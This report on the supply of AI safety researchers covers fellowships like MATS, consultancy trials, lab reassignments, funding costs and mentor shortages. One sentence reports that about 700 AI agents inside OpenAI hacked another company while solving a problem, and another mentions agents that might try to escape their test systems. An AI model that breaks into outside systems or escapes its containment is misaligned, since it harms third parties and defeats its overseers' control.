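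A work trial in July and August 2025 tested what such firms could do. The team approached 40 of the 403 consultancies and 57 other companies. Twenty applied, and eight took part in the three-day trial, each with the equivalent of two full-time staff. (The paper's discussion puts the number in the trial at 20, apparently by mistake.) The firms had to implement a method for making a language model forget selected information in stages, and add it to an existing research codebase. Two machine learning researchers marked the results.

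Three firms scored above 90 per cent, two passed conditionally with scores between 50 and 70 per cent, and three failed. With only eight firms, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 90 per cent. These firms had also volunteered and been selected, so the pass rate for a typical consultancy would probably be lower. Still, the results show that some firms with little or no record in AI safety can complete a difficult experiment in the field within days.

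Setting the research direction was harder. Even very competent firms preferred to have an outside senior researcher, whom Schons and colleagues call a "vision holder", decide what the project should achieve. Consultancies could therefore give existing research leads more staff, but they seem unlikely to produce many new leads. Not all 1,121 people would count as qualified researchers in the strict sense either, because the CV ratings measured technical skill rather than the ability to work with little supervision.

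Not all of them are available, either. Smaller firms often had no spare staff, and larger ones wanted contracts above a minimum size. Prices in the trial ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, although two firms worked for free. At 2,000 hours a year, that is $90,000 to $700,000 per person. If funders hired a tenth of the estimated total, they would gain about 112 people, equal to 19 per cent of the technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count. That would be a useful addition, but someone would have to direct their work.

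### Moves inside AI companies

Frontier labs can move people much faster than outside organisations can recruit them. In August 2026 Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The engineers did not have to find a new employer, move house or prove themselves to strangers, so reassignment avoids most of the obstacles that keep concerned researchers in their existing jobs.

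Few of these engineers would count as AI safety researchers, however, because little of their work is research into how models behave. Security staff stop outsiders from stealing models or breaking into company systems, reliability staff keep services running, and privacy staff protect users' data. This work can reduce harm, and secure systems matter a great deal when a company tests AI agents that might try to escape from them.

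The choice of definition greatly affects the numbers. McAleese counted 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic in 2025. Adding the 150 engineers would make the company's total almost five times as large and increase his count for the whole field by 25 per cent in a single month. Using that increase to estimate how the supply of researchers responds to money or public concern would be badly misleading.

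The engineers may still help indirectly by maintaining test systems, which gives safety researchers more time for experiments. Some product engineers may also move into research after working alongside safety teams, while others may return to product work once the company considers safety less urgent. A better measure would be the number of people still working on safety research a year after an internal transfer, but AI companies do not seem to publish it.

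### Did the incidents of 2026 bring in new researchers?

Public alarm about AI grew sharply in the summer of 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked another company while trying to solve a problem. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. No published figures appear to show that more machine learning researchers have moved into safety as a result.

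Some of the best-known people who spoke out already worked on safety, so they are not new recruits. Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10 per cent, works on alignment at Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, called a chance of at least 10 per cent "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Their warnings may persuade others to join the field.

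Concern about AI can also lead researchers to leave their jobs. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists other departures in 2026, including Mrinank Sharma, who led safety work at Anthropic, and Alex Turner of Google DeepMind. The field keeps their skills if they move to nonprofits or universities, but if they stop doing research, public alarm has reduced the number of experienced people, at least for a while.

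After the incidents, between 1 and 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it, apparently in the same survey. In December 2024, 34 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ and the newer sample is small, so it is unclear whether opinion changed much. In any case, many people who want AI companies to slow down have no plans to change jobs.

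Even if the incidents did persuade people to move, most would not yet appear in headcounts. Many winter programmes had already closed applications by October 2026, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an online directory. The directory also lists new routes for senior people, such as the Anthropic Residency, which offers established technical leaders paid research placements of six weeks to six months. These placements let them try a new field before leaving their current careers, though some may not work on safety.

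Headcounts from 2027 will be hard to interpret because funding also rose sharply in 2026. Application records could help separate the effect of the incidents from that of the funding. If programmes recorded applicants' previous jobs and application dates, researchers could check whether applications from experienced machine learning staff jumped in the weeks after each incident, when available funding had hardly changed. They could then follow those applicants for a year or two to see how many took safety jobs and stayed in them.

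## What do fellowships and training programmes add?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025. The field would have to triple in a year to employ them all. How much the programmes add to the supply of researchers depends on how many graduates go on to do safety research and how many of those would have done it anyway. Programmes publish many figures on the first but almost none on the second.

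### From a first course to a job

A newcomer can start with an online course from BlueDot Impact, which introduces the risks and the main lines of research. Someone who can already program might then attend a bootcamp such as ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills needed for experiments on language models. The next step is research under a mentor. SPAR offers this remotely and part-time, without a stipend, while MATS offers it full-time with funding. SPAR accepted about 300 people in one 2025 round, roughly three times as many as a MATS cohort. The last step is a job, or sometimes another fellowship.

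The early stages of training are cheap. ML4Good (2026) runs eight-day residential bootcamps and pays participants' costs. Each bootcamp typically attracts 130 to 150 applications for about 20 places and costs around €30,000, or €1,500 per participant.

Few people seem to go through several programmes in sequence. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* draws on 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had taken part in at least one of nine fellowships. Of the 218 from MATS, only 15 per cent had done another fellowship first. Thirteen had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, and seven between ARENA and MATS. People may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles, so the true numbers are probably higher. Still, most fellows appear to come from outside the existing programmes, as the field needs if it is to recruit from the much larger machine learning profession. About a fifth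 of the people in the dataset had done more than one fellowship, so adding up every programme's graduates counts some people more than once.

Fellowships and training programmes lead mainly to research. *AI Safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, a forum post, argues that almost all entry programmes target researchers, despite broad agreement that research is not the most neglected career in the field. Such programmes can make the supply of junior researchers more elastic while doing little for the supply of managers or founders. MATS added a track for founders and fieldbuilders in autumn 2026.

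### What the full-time fellowships offer

An informal grid of programmes in *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* puts MATS in the most advanced group, with the Anthropic Fellows Program, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship and Astra, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation. The table compares their terms.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Stipend per week | Compute budget |
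|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 in total | $1,250 | $12,000 in total |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | about $1,150 | $8,000 a month |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | about $1,940 | about $15,000 a month |
| Anthropic, first call | 6 months | $2,100 a week | $2,100 | about $10,000 a month, including other research costs |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | $3,850 | about $15,000 a month |
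| OpenAI, 2026–27 | almost 5 months | monthly, amount not announced | unknown | amount not announced |

MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel, which narrows the gap with Anthropic. About three-quarters of its fellows continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

The weekly stipend for Anthropic's fellowship has risen by 83 per cent since the company first advertised the programme. Anthropic says more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Over 65 per cent have published work from the fellowship, and over 35 per cent of those in past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. If that share held for all 200, Anthropic would have hired at least 70 people this way, more than the 40 technical safety staff McAleese estimated it had in 2025. Either his estimate was too low or the fellowship has become one of the company's main sources of safety staff.

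The publication rate may have fallen as the programme grew. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a page for its graduate students, says that over 80 per cent of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers. Some recent fellows may not have had time to publish. Not all fellows work on safety. Business Today reported in May 2026 that the programme also had tracks in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and in the performance of machine learning systems. It also reported that between 25 and 50 per cent of earlier fellows received job offers, depending on the cohort.

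OpenAI (2026) announced its pilot fellowship in April, to run from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows can work at Constellation in Berkeley or remotely, and should produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper or a dataset. They get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. The announcement does not include the number of places, and the first fellows are still at work, so there are no hiring results yet.

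Higher stipends may not attract many more fellows. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have taken part for no stipend. Alumni who enjoyed the programme may overstate how much pay they would have given up for it, but the answer is consistent with people joining out of concern about AI rather than for the pay.

### How applications and places have grown

MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications, according to Kidd. By summer 2025 it accepted 4.3 per cent, or about 7 per cent of those who completed every stage of the application. Applicants per place rose from three to 23, or to 14 if only completed applications are counted. The number of places also grew, so total applications must have risen faster than that ratio.

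Counts for later cohorts come from a set of unsigned working documents about how MATS selects fellows. Their commentary sometimes contradicts their own tables, so the tables are the better guide. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives these totals:

| Cohort | Season | Completed applications |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | summer 2024 | 1,184 |
| 7 | winter 2024–25 | 878 |
| 8 | summer 2025 | 1,454 |
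| 9 | winter 2025–26 | 1,296 |
| 10 | summer 2026 | 2,210 |

The jump in applications for cohort 10 is probably partly due to counting applicants at different stages. The summer 2025 figure of 1,454 seems to cover only people who completed every stage, since about 100 fellows from 1,454 applications is 7 per cent, which matches Kidd's figure for that group. His other figure, 4.3 per cent, implies about 2,300 people at the first stage that summer. The 2,210 for cohort 10 looks like a first-stage count too, and if so, applications did not grow between the two summers. Cohort 10's applicants also included 569 people (26 per cent) who had applied to MATS before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*.

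Applications also exaggerate how many suitable people MATS turned away. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows cohort 10 through the selection process, with duplicate applications removed:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed an initial automated screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors' groups | 804 | 36.5% |
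| Went on to a test, interview or ranking | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one group | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS had 17 applicants for each offer, but its mentors ranked only 1.5. The 63 ranked applicants who did not receive an offer went on a waiting list. MATS could have filled 50% more places with people its mentors had already approved, if it had found someone to supervise them. The real surplus may be larger, because a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank ten. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people had accepted an offer by the time of the analysis, so losing candidates to other opportunities was a fairly small problem.

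The number of places has started to catch up with interest. MATS took about 100 fellows in each of its two cohorts in 2025, and Kidd planned to raise the summer and winter cohorts to 120 and add a third in autumn. If the autumn cohort is the same size, MATS will have grown from about 200 places a year to 360. Pivotal, another fellowship, grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. One forum commenter guessed that acceptance rates across AI safety programmes had stayed largely constant over about two years because places had grown along with interest. The rapid rise in competition at MATS may therefore have happened mainly in its first three years.

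### Have participants got better or worse?

A larger pool of applicants should let a programme choose better people, unless the newcomers are mainly better at applying. Kidd argued in an online exchange in late 2025 that MATS had steadily raised its standard. He cited its falling acceptance rate and said mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all improved.

A critic who hires for Lightcone, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, thought the typical participant had clearly got worse over the last few cohorts. The critic claimed that by the end of the programme, half of them couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Recent participants might be better machine learning researchers than the early ones, but the critic thought they contributed less to the field. A falling acceptance rate was not enough to refute this, because a prestigious programme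 also attracts people who know how to look good on an application.

Kidd disputed the claim about half the participants. He thought the critic had really noticed a shift from theoretical to experimental research, which he welcomed. He said many mentors now cared more about whether a fellow could do research than about knowledge of AI strategy. Another researcher who had mentored at MATS cared less about whether fellows worried about extinction, but thought most of the projects at a recent poster session were shallow. He suggested that fellows' careers benefit most from work with a visible result, even when a mentor would prefer them to spend three months thinking.

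The mentor ratings in MATS (2026), a summary of the working documents, don't suggest that the quality of fellows has steadily risen or fallen. In each of cohorts 6 to 9, mentors gave fellows an average of between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 and considered roughly 25 to 35 per cent of them high quality. The ratings may not be comparable across cohorts, because mentors change and may expect more as the field matures. The coding test is worse evidence. In three cohorts, it predicted who got in but not how well mentors thought fellows did afterwards. This may be partly because nearly everyone admitted had a good score, but it means that a rise in scores is weak evidence of a rise in research ability.

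Applicants did become more highly educated. The share with doctorates rose from 20 per cent in cohort 6 to 28 per cent in cohort 9, which means the number of such applicants grew by about half while total applications grew by 9 per cent. (The commentary in the working document says that the share has shrunk. It does drop to 8 per cent in cohort 10, but the education figures for that cohort add up to only 75 per cent, so some data are probably missing.)

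MATS has also begun to check whether applicants understand the risks from AI. For cohort 10, it asked them to rank several risks and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ordering, according to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*. This could filter out people with no interest in the subject, although a determined applicant could learn the expected answer.

There is little sign that fellows' technical ability has declined, but these figures don't measure whether fellows have become worse at choosing important problems. Ratings from the same mentor across several cohorts would be the most useful evidence on either point, and the critic asked whether MATS had them.

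### Where alumni go

About 80 per cent of MATS alumni work in AI safety or security, according to MATS, and Kidd gave the same figure for alumni from before 2025. Neither explained how MATS arrived at it. In the 2024 survey, 56 of the 72 respondents (78 per cent) worked on alignment, but the response rate was 46 per cent, which implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the people who didn't reply worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did.

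*Astra Fellowship*, a recruitment post for another late-stage fellowship, says that 80 per cent of its first cohort found full-time safety roles. Clay estimated that around 80 per cent of alumni from the nine fellowships he studied were still in AI safety, but he produced the estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement, and called it directional. It is probably too high, because his profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention the fellowship on LinkedIn.

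MATS had 446 alumni by the start of 2026. If 80 per cent of them worked in safety, that would be 357 people, or a third of McAleese's total for the whole field. A share that large is possible, especially if his count missed many people, but it would be remarkable for one fellowship. Some recent alumni may also be in the MATS extension rather than in a job elsewhere.

Alumni at frontier labs are harder to count. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 fellows, or 4.5 per cent, worked at frontier labs outside teams explicitly devoted to safety, but he did not publish a breakdown by company or role. The share in capabilities work could be lower, since some of the 30 may work on security or policy, or higher, if people who moved into capabilities work tend to leave the fellowship off their profiles.

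The most recent MATS alumni survey is inconclusive on this point. MATS analysed 106 responses from 2025 and reported, in the same table, that 50 to 100 per cent of respondents were at a frontier lab and 83 to 100 per cent were at an AI safety organisation, depending on the cohort. The categories must overlap heavily, or the frontier lab column measures something other than current jobs.

Some graduates also start companies that could speed up AI development. Kidd knew of only two startups with roots in AI safety that made reinforcement learning tasks, which AI companies use to make their models more capable. His critic expected many more within a year or two, because making them had only recently become so profitable.

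### Would they have become researchers anyway?

Suppose a fellow takes a job at a safety organisation after finishing MATS. The programme has not added a researcher if the fellow would have got the same job without it, or if the fellow was hired in place of an equally good candidate who then had to leave the field. A placement rate of 80 per cent is therefore compatible with a large effect on the number of researchers or with none.

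Many fellows would probably have entered the field without a fellowship. MATS picks the strongest applicants, who are the most likely to do well with or without help. Those who would have taken part unpaid were presumably already very keen to work on AI safety. Kidd accepts much of this, and says MATS mainly aims to get people into safety careers as fast as possible.

In the 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, though many of those who answered "possibly" were unsure. Others said that MATS had brought their publication forward, 10 per cent by more than six months and 14 per cent by one to six months.

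In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents said MATS had helped by improving their research or technical skills, 30 by strengthening their CV, 24 by giving them professional connections and 21 by providing a reference from their mentor. Better skills increase the number of people able to do the work. A stronger CV or a reference may only help a fellow beat another applicant to the same post, although it can also save an employer from screening hundreds of unknown applicants.

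An evaluation specialist audited 17 AI safety talent programmes in 2026, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR, BlueDot and the Anthropic fellowship, and found that none had published a comparison of participants with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. The specialist proposed comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff score for admission, a method called regression discontinuity. The two groups start out almost equally promising, so a large difference in how many work in safety 18 months later would probably come from the programme. Much of the data already exists, since programmes keep applicants' scores and most people's jobs are public.

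The method works best when small differences in score are mostly noise, and at MATS they seem to be. Information from the application explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in cohorts 7 to 9. Success was similarly hard to predict in one set of ratings of 60 junior researchers, where the two who eventually did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

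Small cohorts are a bigger obstacle. If MATS compared the 63 people on cohort 10's waiting list with the 63 lowest-ranked people who received offers, it might find that 60 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second worked in safety. The margin of error on that 20-point difference would be about 16 percentage points. Combining four such cohorts would cut it to about 8. A fellowship with 15 places would need to pool its records with other programmes.

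Even a precise answer would apply only to people near the cutoff. Someone who has run bootcamps for ML4Good objected that the three best participants in a group of 15 often matter more than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison near the cutoff never includes them. The evaluation specialist replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Many rejected applicants apply again, as a quarter of cohort 10 did, and others join SPAR or Astra. Comparing rejected applicants with MATS fellows therefore shows what MATS adds beyond the other programmes, which could be very little even if the programmes together add a great deal.

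A randomised trial would give clearer evidence. Some people suggested holding a lottery among the best applicants for one cohort, although one commenter thought it unfair that even the top candidate could miss out. Kidd objected that mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, when there may be only a few years before AI becomes extremely powerful. Neither objection rules out a study of past applicants, which would not take a place from anyone or require anything of mentors. Kidd has also said that Coefficient Giving investigated MATS in detail several times, but it has not published the results.

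### What an added researcher costs

Each additional MATS fellow costs $40,800, according to Kidd. The cost of each additional researcher depends on how many fellows would have entered the field anyway:

cost per added researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (share in safety after the fellowship − share who would have been in safety without it)

If 80 per cent of fellows end up in safety, the results for a group of 100 are:

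| Share who would have entered anyway | Researchers added | Cost per added researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | $51,000 |
| 40% | 40 | $102,000 |
| 60% | 20 | $204,000 |
| 70% | 10 | $408,000 |

The cost varies eightfold between the rows of the table, and nobody knows which row is right. If half of the added researchers took posts that equally good people would otherwise have filled, every cost in the table would double. The starting figure of $40,800 may also be too low, because it may not include the extension that most fellows go on to. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $2.3 million for the research expenses of the winter 2024–25 cohort, which would be $23,000 per fellow if there were 100 fellows.

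These are one-off costs, whereas a salary recurs every year. Even $204,000 could be worth spending on someone who stays in the field for a decade, as long as an employer can afford to hire them.

MATS can be worth the money even if it adds nobody to the field in the long run. Suppose all 80 people would have entered the field eventually, but the fellowship brings them in a year earlier. The 100 fellowships then produce 80 extra years of research for $4.08 million, or $51,000 for each extra year. If people enter only six months earlier, each extra year costs $102,000. The sooner AI systems can do safety research themselves, the more of the programme's value comes from bringing people in earlier.

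The table counts all researchers equally, which probably understates the effect of fellows who become founders. About 10 per cent of MATS alumni have founded safety organisations or teams. Hobbhahn, an alumnus, has said that Apollo Research almost certainly would not exist without MATS. A new organisation creates posts, and some of the people who fill them would otherwise have worked outside the field. If one fellow in 100 founded a group of 20 that would not otherwise have existed, and half its staff were new to safety, the group would add ten researchers, as many as the entire cohort adds in the last row of the table.

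## Is a shortage of mentors what limits growth?

Employers in AI safety describe experienced supervisors as scarcer than money or promising juniors. Yet many more researchers volunteer to mentor on three-month fellowships than the programmes accept. Both can be true, because meeting a fellow for a few hours a week over one summer is a much smaller commitment than training an employee for several years. The shortage of supervisors probably slows hiring, but extra fellowship places alone are unlikely to end it.

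### What a mentor provides

A new researcher needs a problem that is worth solving and small enough to finish. Choosing one takes experience, so mentors usually help. In MATS's winter 2023–24 programme, mentors most often shaped a project with the fellow, while some assigned a topic or offered a list. Mentors also catch errors. A surprising result may be a discovery or a bug in the code, and someone who has seen the same bug before can save a junior researcher weeks of work. The median fellow that winter spent two hours a week communicating with their mentor.

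A mentor can also vouch for a junior. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references were of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". They trusted researchers whose standards they already knew. When MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows, references from people at AI safety organisations predicted who got in better than any other type of reference. But MATS reports that in earlier cohorts these references only modestly predicted mentors' later ratings of fellows, and most of that link disappeared after controlling for other information about the applicants. A well-known referee may therefore improve a junior's chances more than the junior's ability justifies.

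Some of the clearest evidence that good supervisors matter comes from mathematics in Nazi Germany. From 1933 the government dismissed Jewish professors and political opponents. Some departments, such as Göttingen's, lost many of their leading mathematicians, while others lost nobody. Fabian Waldinger's *Quality Matters* (2010) compared how doctoral students in the two groups of departments fared before and after the dismissals. Comparing departments is normally misleading because the best students choose the best ones, but these changes in professors had nothing to do with the students. Waldinger found that raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation increased a student's chance of becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points and of publishing the dissertation in a top journal by 13 points.

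Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* (2012) found no evidence that the established scientists who stayed in Germany became less productive when they lost distinguished colleagues. Good senior researchers therefore seem to matter most to people who are still learning. A doctorate takes years, so a mentor's effect during a three-month fellowship may be much smaller. Still, the results are a reason not to solve a shortage of mentors by accepting much weaker ones.

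### What employers told MATS

John Teichman of MATS conducted all 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025, analysed them and wrote the report. Most interviewees were team leads, programme leads, founders or hiring managers. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included funders, think tanks, AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies and government bodies. The interviews dealt mainly with technical work, so the findings on governance are based on fewer people. MATS called the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and for most findings it did not say how many interviewees agreed.

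The interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls, and that an organisation that grows too quickly can overwhelm its senior researchers. They said employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, who are usually experienced already. To avoid hiring mistakes, employers rely mainly on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a trusted colleague who has.

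A lower salary does not make a weaker candidate attractive when supervision time is scarce. Suppose a research lead has eight hours a week for supervision, and one candidate would need one hour a week while another would need four. The lead could supervise eight people like the first but only two like the second, so the second would have to be four times as productive to justify the lead's time. An employer with plenty of money and few leads will leave a post empty rather than fill it with someone who needs a lot of help.

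The effects also reinforce each other. Junior researchers without a mentor find it hard to get a trusted reference, and without that reference they struggle to get a job where they can gain experience. As a result, fewer junior researchers become mentors.

Earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team said that managers were its most important hires and that management capacity would probably limit its growth. MATS interviewed 31 people in the field that winter and spring. A co-author of the resulting study reported that many of them wanted something like 50 more researchers to run experiments, ten people to manage them, and one or two to develop new research directions. The co-author thought each line of research could probably absorb more than 100 experimenters if it had enough managers, and that funding was a smaller constraint.

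However, these sources are not very independent of each other. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion but cautions that much of the published evidence comes from a few people and organisations, especially Kidd and MATS. MATS runs a mentoring programme and was asking for donations when it published the interviews. The interviewees may still be right, but documents that repeat their finding shouldn't be counted as separate confirmations of it.

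### How fast could the number of research leads grow?

A simple model shows why a shortage of supervisors could last for years:

S(t+1) = (1 − a) × S(t) + q × k × S(t−3)

Here S(t) is the number of research leads in year t, a is the share of leads who leave each year, k is the number of new juniors each lead takes on per year, and q is the share of those juniors who become leads. Becoming a lead takes a junior four years, from year t−3 to year t+1.

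Nobody appears to have measured these quantities for AI safety, so the values below are only illustrative. Suppose 10 per cent of leads leave each year, each lead takes on two juniors a year, and 15 per cent of juniors become leads. If the number of leads eventually grows by a constant factor g each year, the equation becomes:

g = 0.9 + 0.3 ÷ g³

The solution is g = 1.116, or growth of 11.6 per cent a year. The table shows the result when one or two of the inputs change.

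| Change to the example | Long-run growth in research leads |
|---|---|
| None | 11.6% a year |
| Each lead takes on four juniors a year | 22.6% |
| Four juniors a year, but only 10% become leads | 15.8% |
| Four juniors a year, but only 7.5% become leads | 11.6% |
| Only 5% of leads leave each year | 14.8% |
| Juniors become leads after two years | 15.9% |

If leads take on twice as many juniors but supervise each one so much less that the share who become leads halves, the field gains no extra leads. It still gains junior researchers, who may be worth having, but each lead has more of them to supervise.

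The delay before juniors become leads also matters. Suppose the field has 100 leads, growing at 11.6 per cent a year, and funders then pay for each lead to take on four juniors instead of two. The extra juniors add no leads for the first three years. In the fourth year there are 185 leads instead of 155. Funders who expect AI systems to take over much of the research within two years would see no extra leads in that time.

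In the example, leads also grow more slowly than the field's technical staff, who grew by about 26 per cent a year between 2022 and 2025, according to McAleese's headline figures. If both rates continued, the number of staff per lead would double in less than six years. Employers would have to supervise people less, hire people who need less supervision, or grow more slowly.

Money affects some inputs more easily than others. A funder can pay for more fellowship places and support staff, which raises k if leads have spare time, but paying leads more does not give them more time. Longer placements and permanent jobs could raise q by keeping promising juniors in research. Better pay may persuade some leads to stay. It is much harder to buy the judgement that a junior gains from several years of seeing projects succeed and fail.

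Funders can also recruit leads from outside, which the equation leaves out. If outside recruits add 5 per cent to the number of leads every year, growth rises from 11.6 to 14.8 per cent, the same increase as from halving the number of leads who leave. Outside recruits can start supervising far sooner than a new junior, and they may have learned to do research under a professor with no safety experience. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that fellows with research experience do much better at MATS on average, and that many people should stay in academia and finish a doctorate. Machine learning professors can therefore do part of the training, even if newcomers still need help choosing a useful safety problem.

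### MATS turns away most would-be mentors

According to Kidd, MATS accepted nearly everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27 per cent for the winter 2026 programme. If a shortage of willing mentors were the main constraint, MATS would presumably still accept nearly all of them.

In winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be MATS mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, almost three times the 80 places MATS planned. Twelve advisers from nonprofits, AI companies, policy organisations and funders rated the applicants out of ten. MATS generally accepted those who scored at least seven, and took some who scored between five and seven to add variety to the research. The table shows the results for the 86 applicants in the published breakdown.

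| Research area | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Share accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Theory of agents and cooperation | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 |

MATS set the cut-offs partly to match the number of places, so some of the mentors it rejected may have been good enough. The low acceptance rate in interpretability might reflect the advisers' views on how much of that research the field needs, rather than the applicants' ability to supervise. But despite a large surplus of volunteers, MATS filled only 77 of its 80 places. Some of the mentors it accepted did not have time for all the fellows it offered them, and it could not arrange enough replacements soon enough.

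The budget clearly limited places in some years, such as winter 2023–24, when MATS could not afford to admit as many fellows as its chosen mentors wanted. But at Kidd's figure of $40,800 per fellow, the other 146 fellows requested in winter 2024–25 would have cost about $6 million, little more than 1 per cent of the field's estimated funding for 2025. Funders could probably have found that sum if they had thought all the rejected mentors were excellent. Doubts about mentor quality, or about how fast MATS could grow, therefore seem more likely than a lack of money to explain the low acceptance rate in winter 2026.

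The number of mentors has continued to grow. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, and Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that mentor applications were rising by about 50 per cent a year, twice the growth rate he gave for the whole field. MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows, or 1.2 fellows per mentor, down from two in winter 2024–25. MATS therefore added mentors much faster than fellows, although some of the 100 probably share fellows, because teams such as Anthropic's supervise projects together.

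According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many other research fellowships, including at least a few in governance, accept fewer people than they have room for, possibly because too few applicants meet their requirements. Those programmes would presumably gain few fellows from having more mentors unless they also lowered their standards.

Governance mentors were harder to find, at least for MATS. Before its two 2024 programmes, MATS approached 25 governance and policy researchers, and only seven more people expressed interest. Kidd thought that other fellowships were already using most of the available mentors and that some researchers might not want to be associated with MATS's focus on alignment. By the following winter, 15 governance researchers had applied and MATS accepted six. The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 thought that people learn policy work best inside government, for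 example in a congressional office. The staff there could teach much of what a newcomer needs without knowing anything about AI safety.

None of this shows that employers have enough supervisors. A fellowship mentor can stop after one summer, while a manager remains responsible for an employee's work and career. Some volunteers may also be quite junior and want help with their own projects. In winter 2023–24, 95 per cent of MATS mentors said that time spent on another fellow would take time away from their own projects. A mentor who spent two hours a week with each of three fellows would use 15 per cent of a 40-hour week on communication alone.

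### How many people can one researcher supervise?

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI were responsible for 10 to 20 people each, and that he believed one person on Anthropic's alignment science team managed 18. The field would hardly need more leads if every lead could supervise 18 juniors, but giving each junior the two hours a week that a typical MATS fellow receives would take a lead 36 hours a week. Half an hour each would take nine hours, which is possible if the juniors already work well alone.

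Teams this large could exist because employers hire only people who need little help. Kidd mentioned the numbers to explain why fast-growing teams reject so many applicants and prefer people who could soon lead others. The 18 people may include senior researchers, so the figure doesn't measure how many beginners one person can train.

A mentor can teach more beginners if part of the training is in groups. Before the winter 2023–24 programme, Neel Nanda ran a five-week course for 30 people. The first three weeks included lectures, discussions and live research sessions. Participants then spent two weeks on research projects in pairs, and Nanda chose ten of them to continue under his supervision. Participants learned partly from each other, and Nanda saw how they worked before he committed more of his time. However, few mentors take as many as ten fellows, and the method may suit interpretability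 better than research that needs larger projects.

### Research managers

Mentors can also save time by giving part of their work to someone else. MATS tried this in autumn 2023 with the fellows mentored by Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic. A research manager met each fellow every week and sent Perez a summary of their progress and problems. The trial went well enough for MATS to offer the service more widely that winter.

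*About my Job*, an account by a senior research manager at MATS in London, describes weekly meetings of about half an hour with each fellow. The manager asks about progress and wellbeing, criticises proposals, helps plan experiments, sets goals for the next week, and prepares the fellow for the next meeting with the mentor.

The direct cost of research managers is low. Pivotal Research offered them £42,000 a year for its winter 2025 fellowship, which lasted two months. Another London fellowship expects a part-time manager to guide 8 to 14 fellows, according to the job advertisement *Research Manager, AI Governance*. With that many fellows, a manager on Pivotal's full-time salary would cost about £500 to £875 per fellow over two months, excluding other employment costs.

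After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows and mentors how much difference research managers had made:

| Self-reported benefit over the ten-week programme | Fellows | Mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase in work accomplished | 14% | 12% |
| Median increase in work accomplished | 10% | 10% |
| Average extra productive hours | 21 | 8.9 |
| Median extra productive hours | 10 | 4 |

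These estimates had no comparison group, and only about 15 mentors answered. They suggest that research managers improve fellows' work but don't free much of a mentor's time. Mentoring another fellow would take about 20 hours over ten weeks, and the median saving of four hours would cover only a fifth of that. When MATS asked whether mentors would have provided the same support themselves, 57 per cent said "probably not", so fellows were mostly getting help they would otherwise have gone without.

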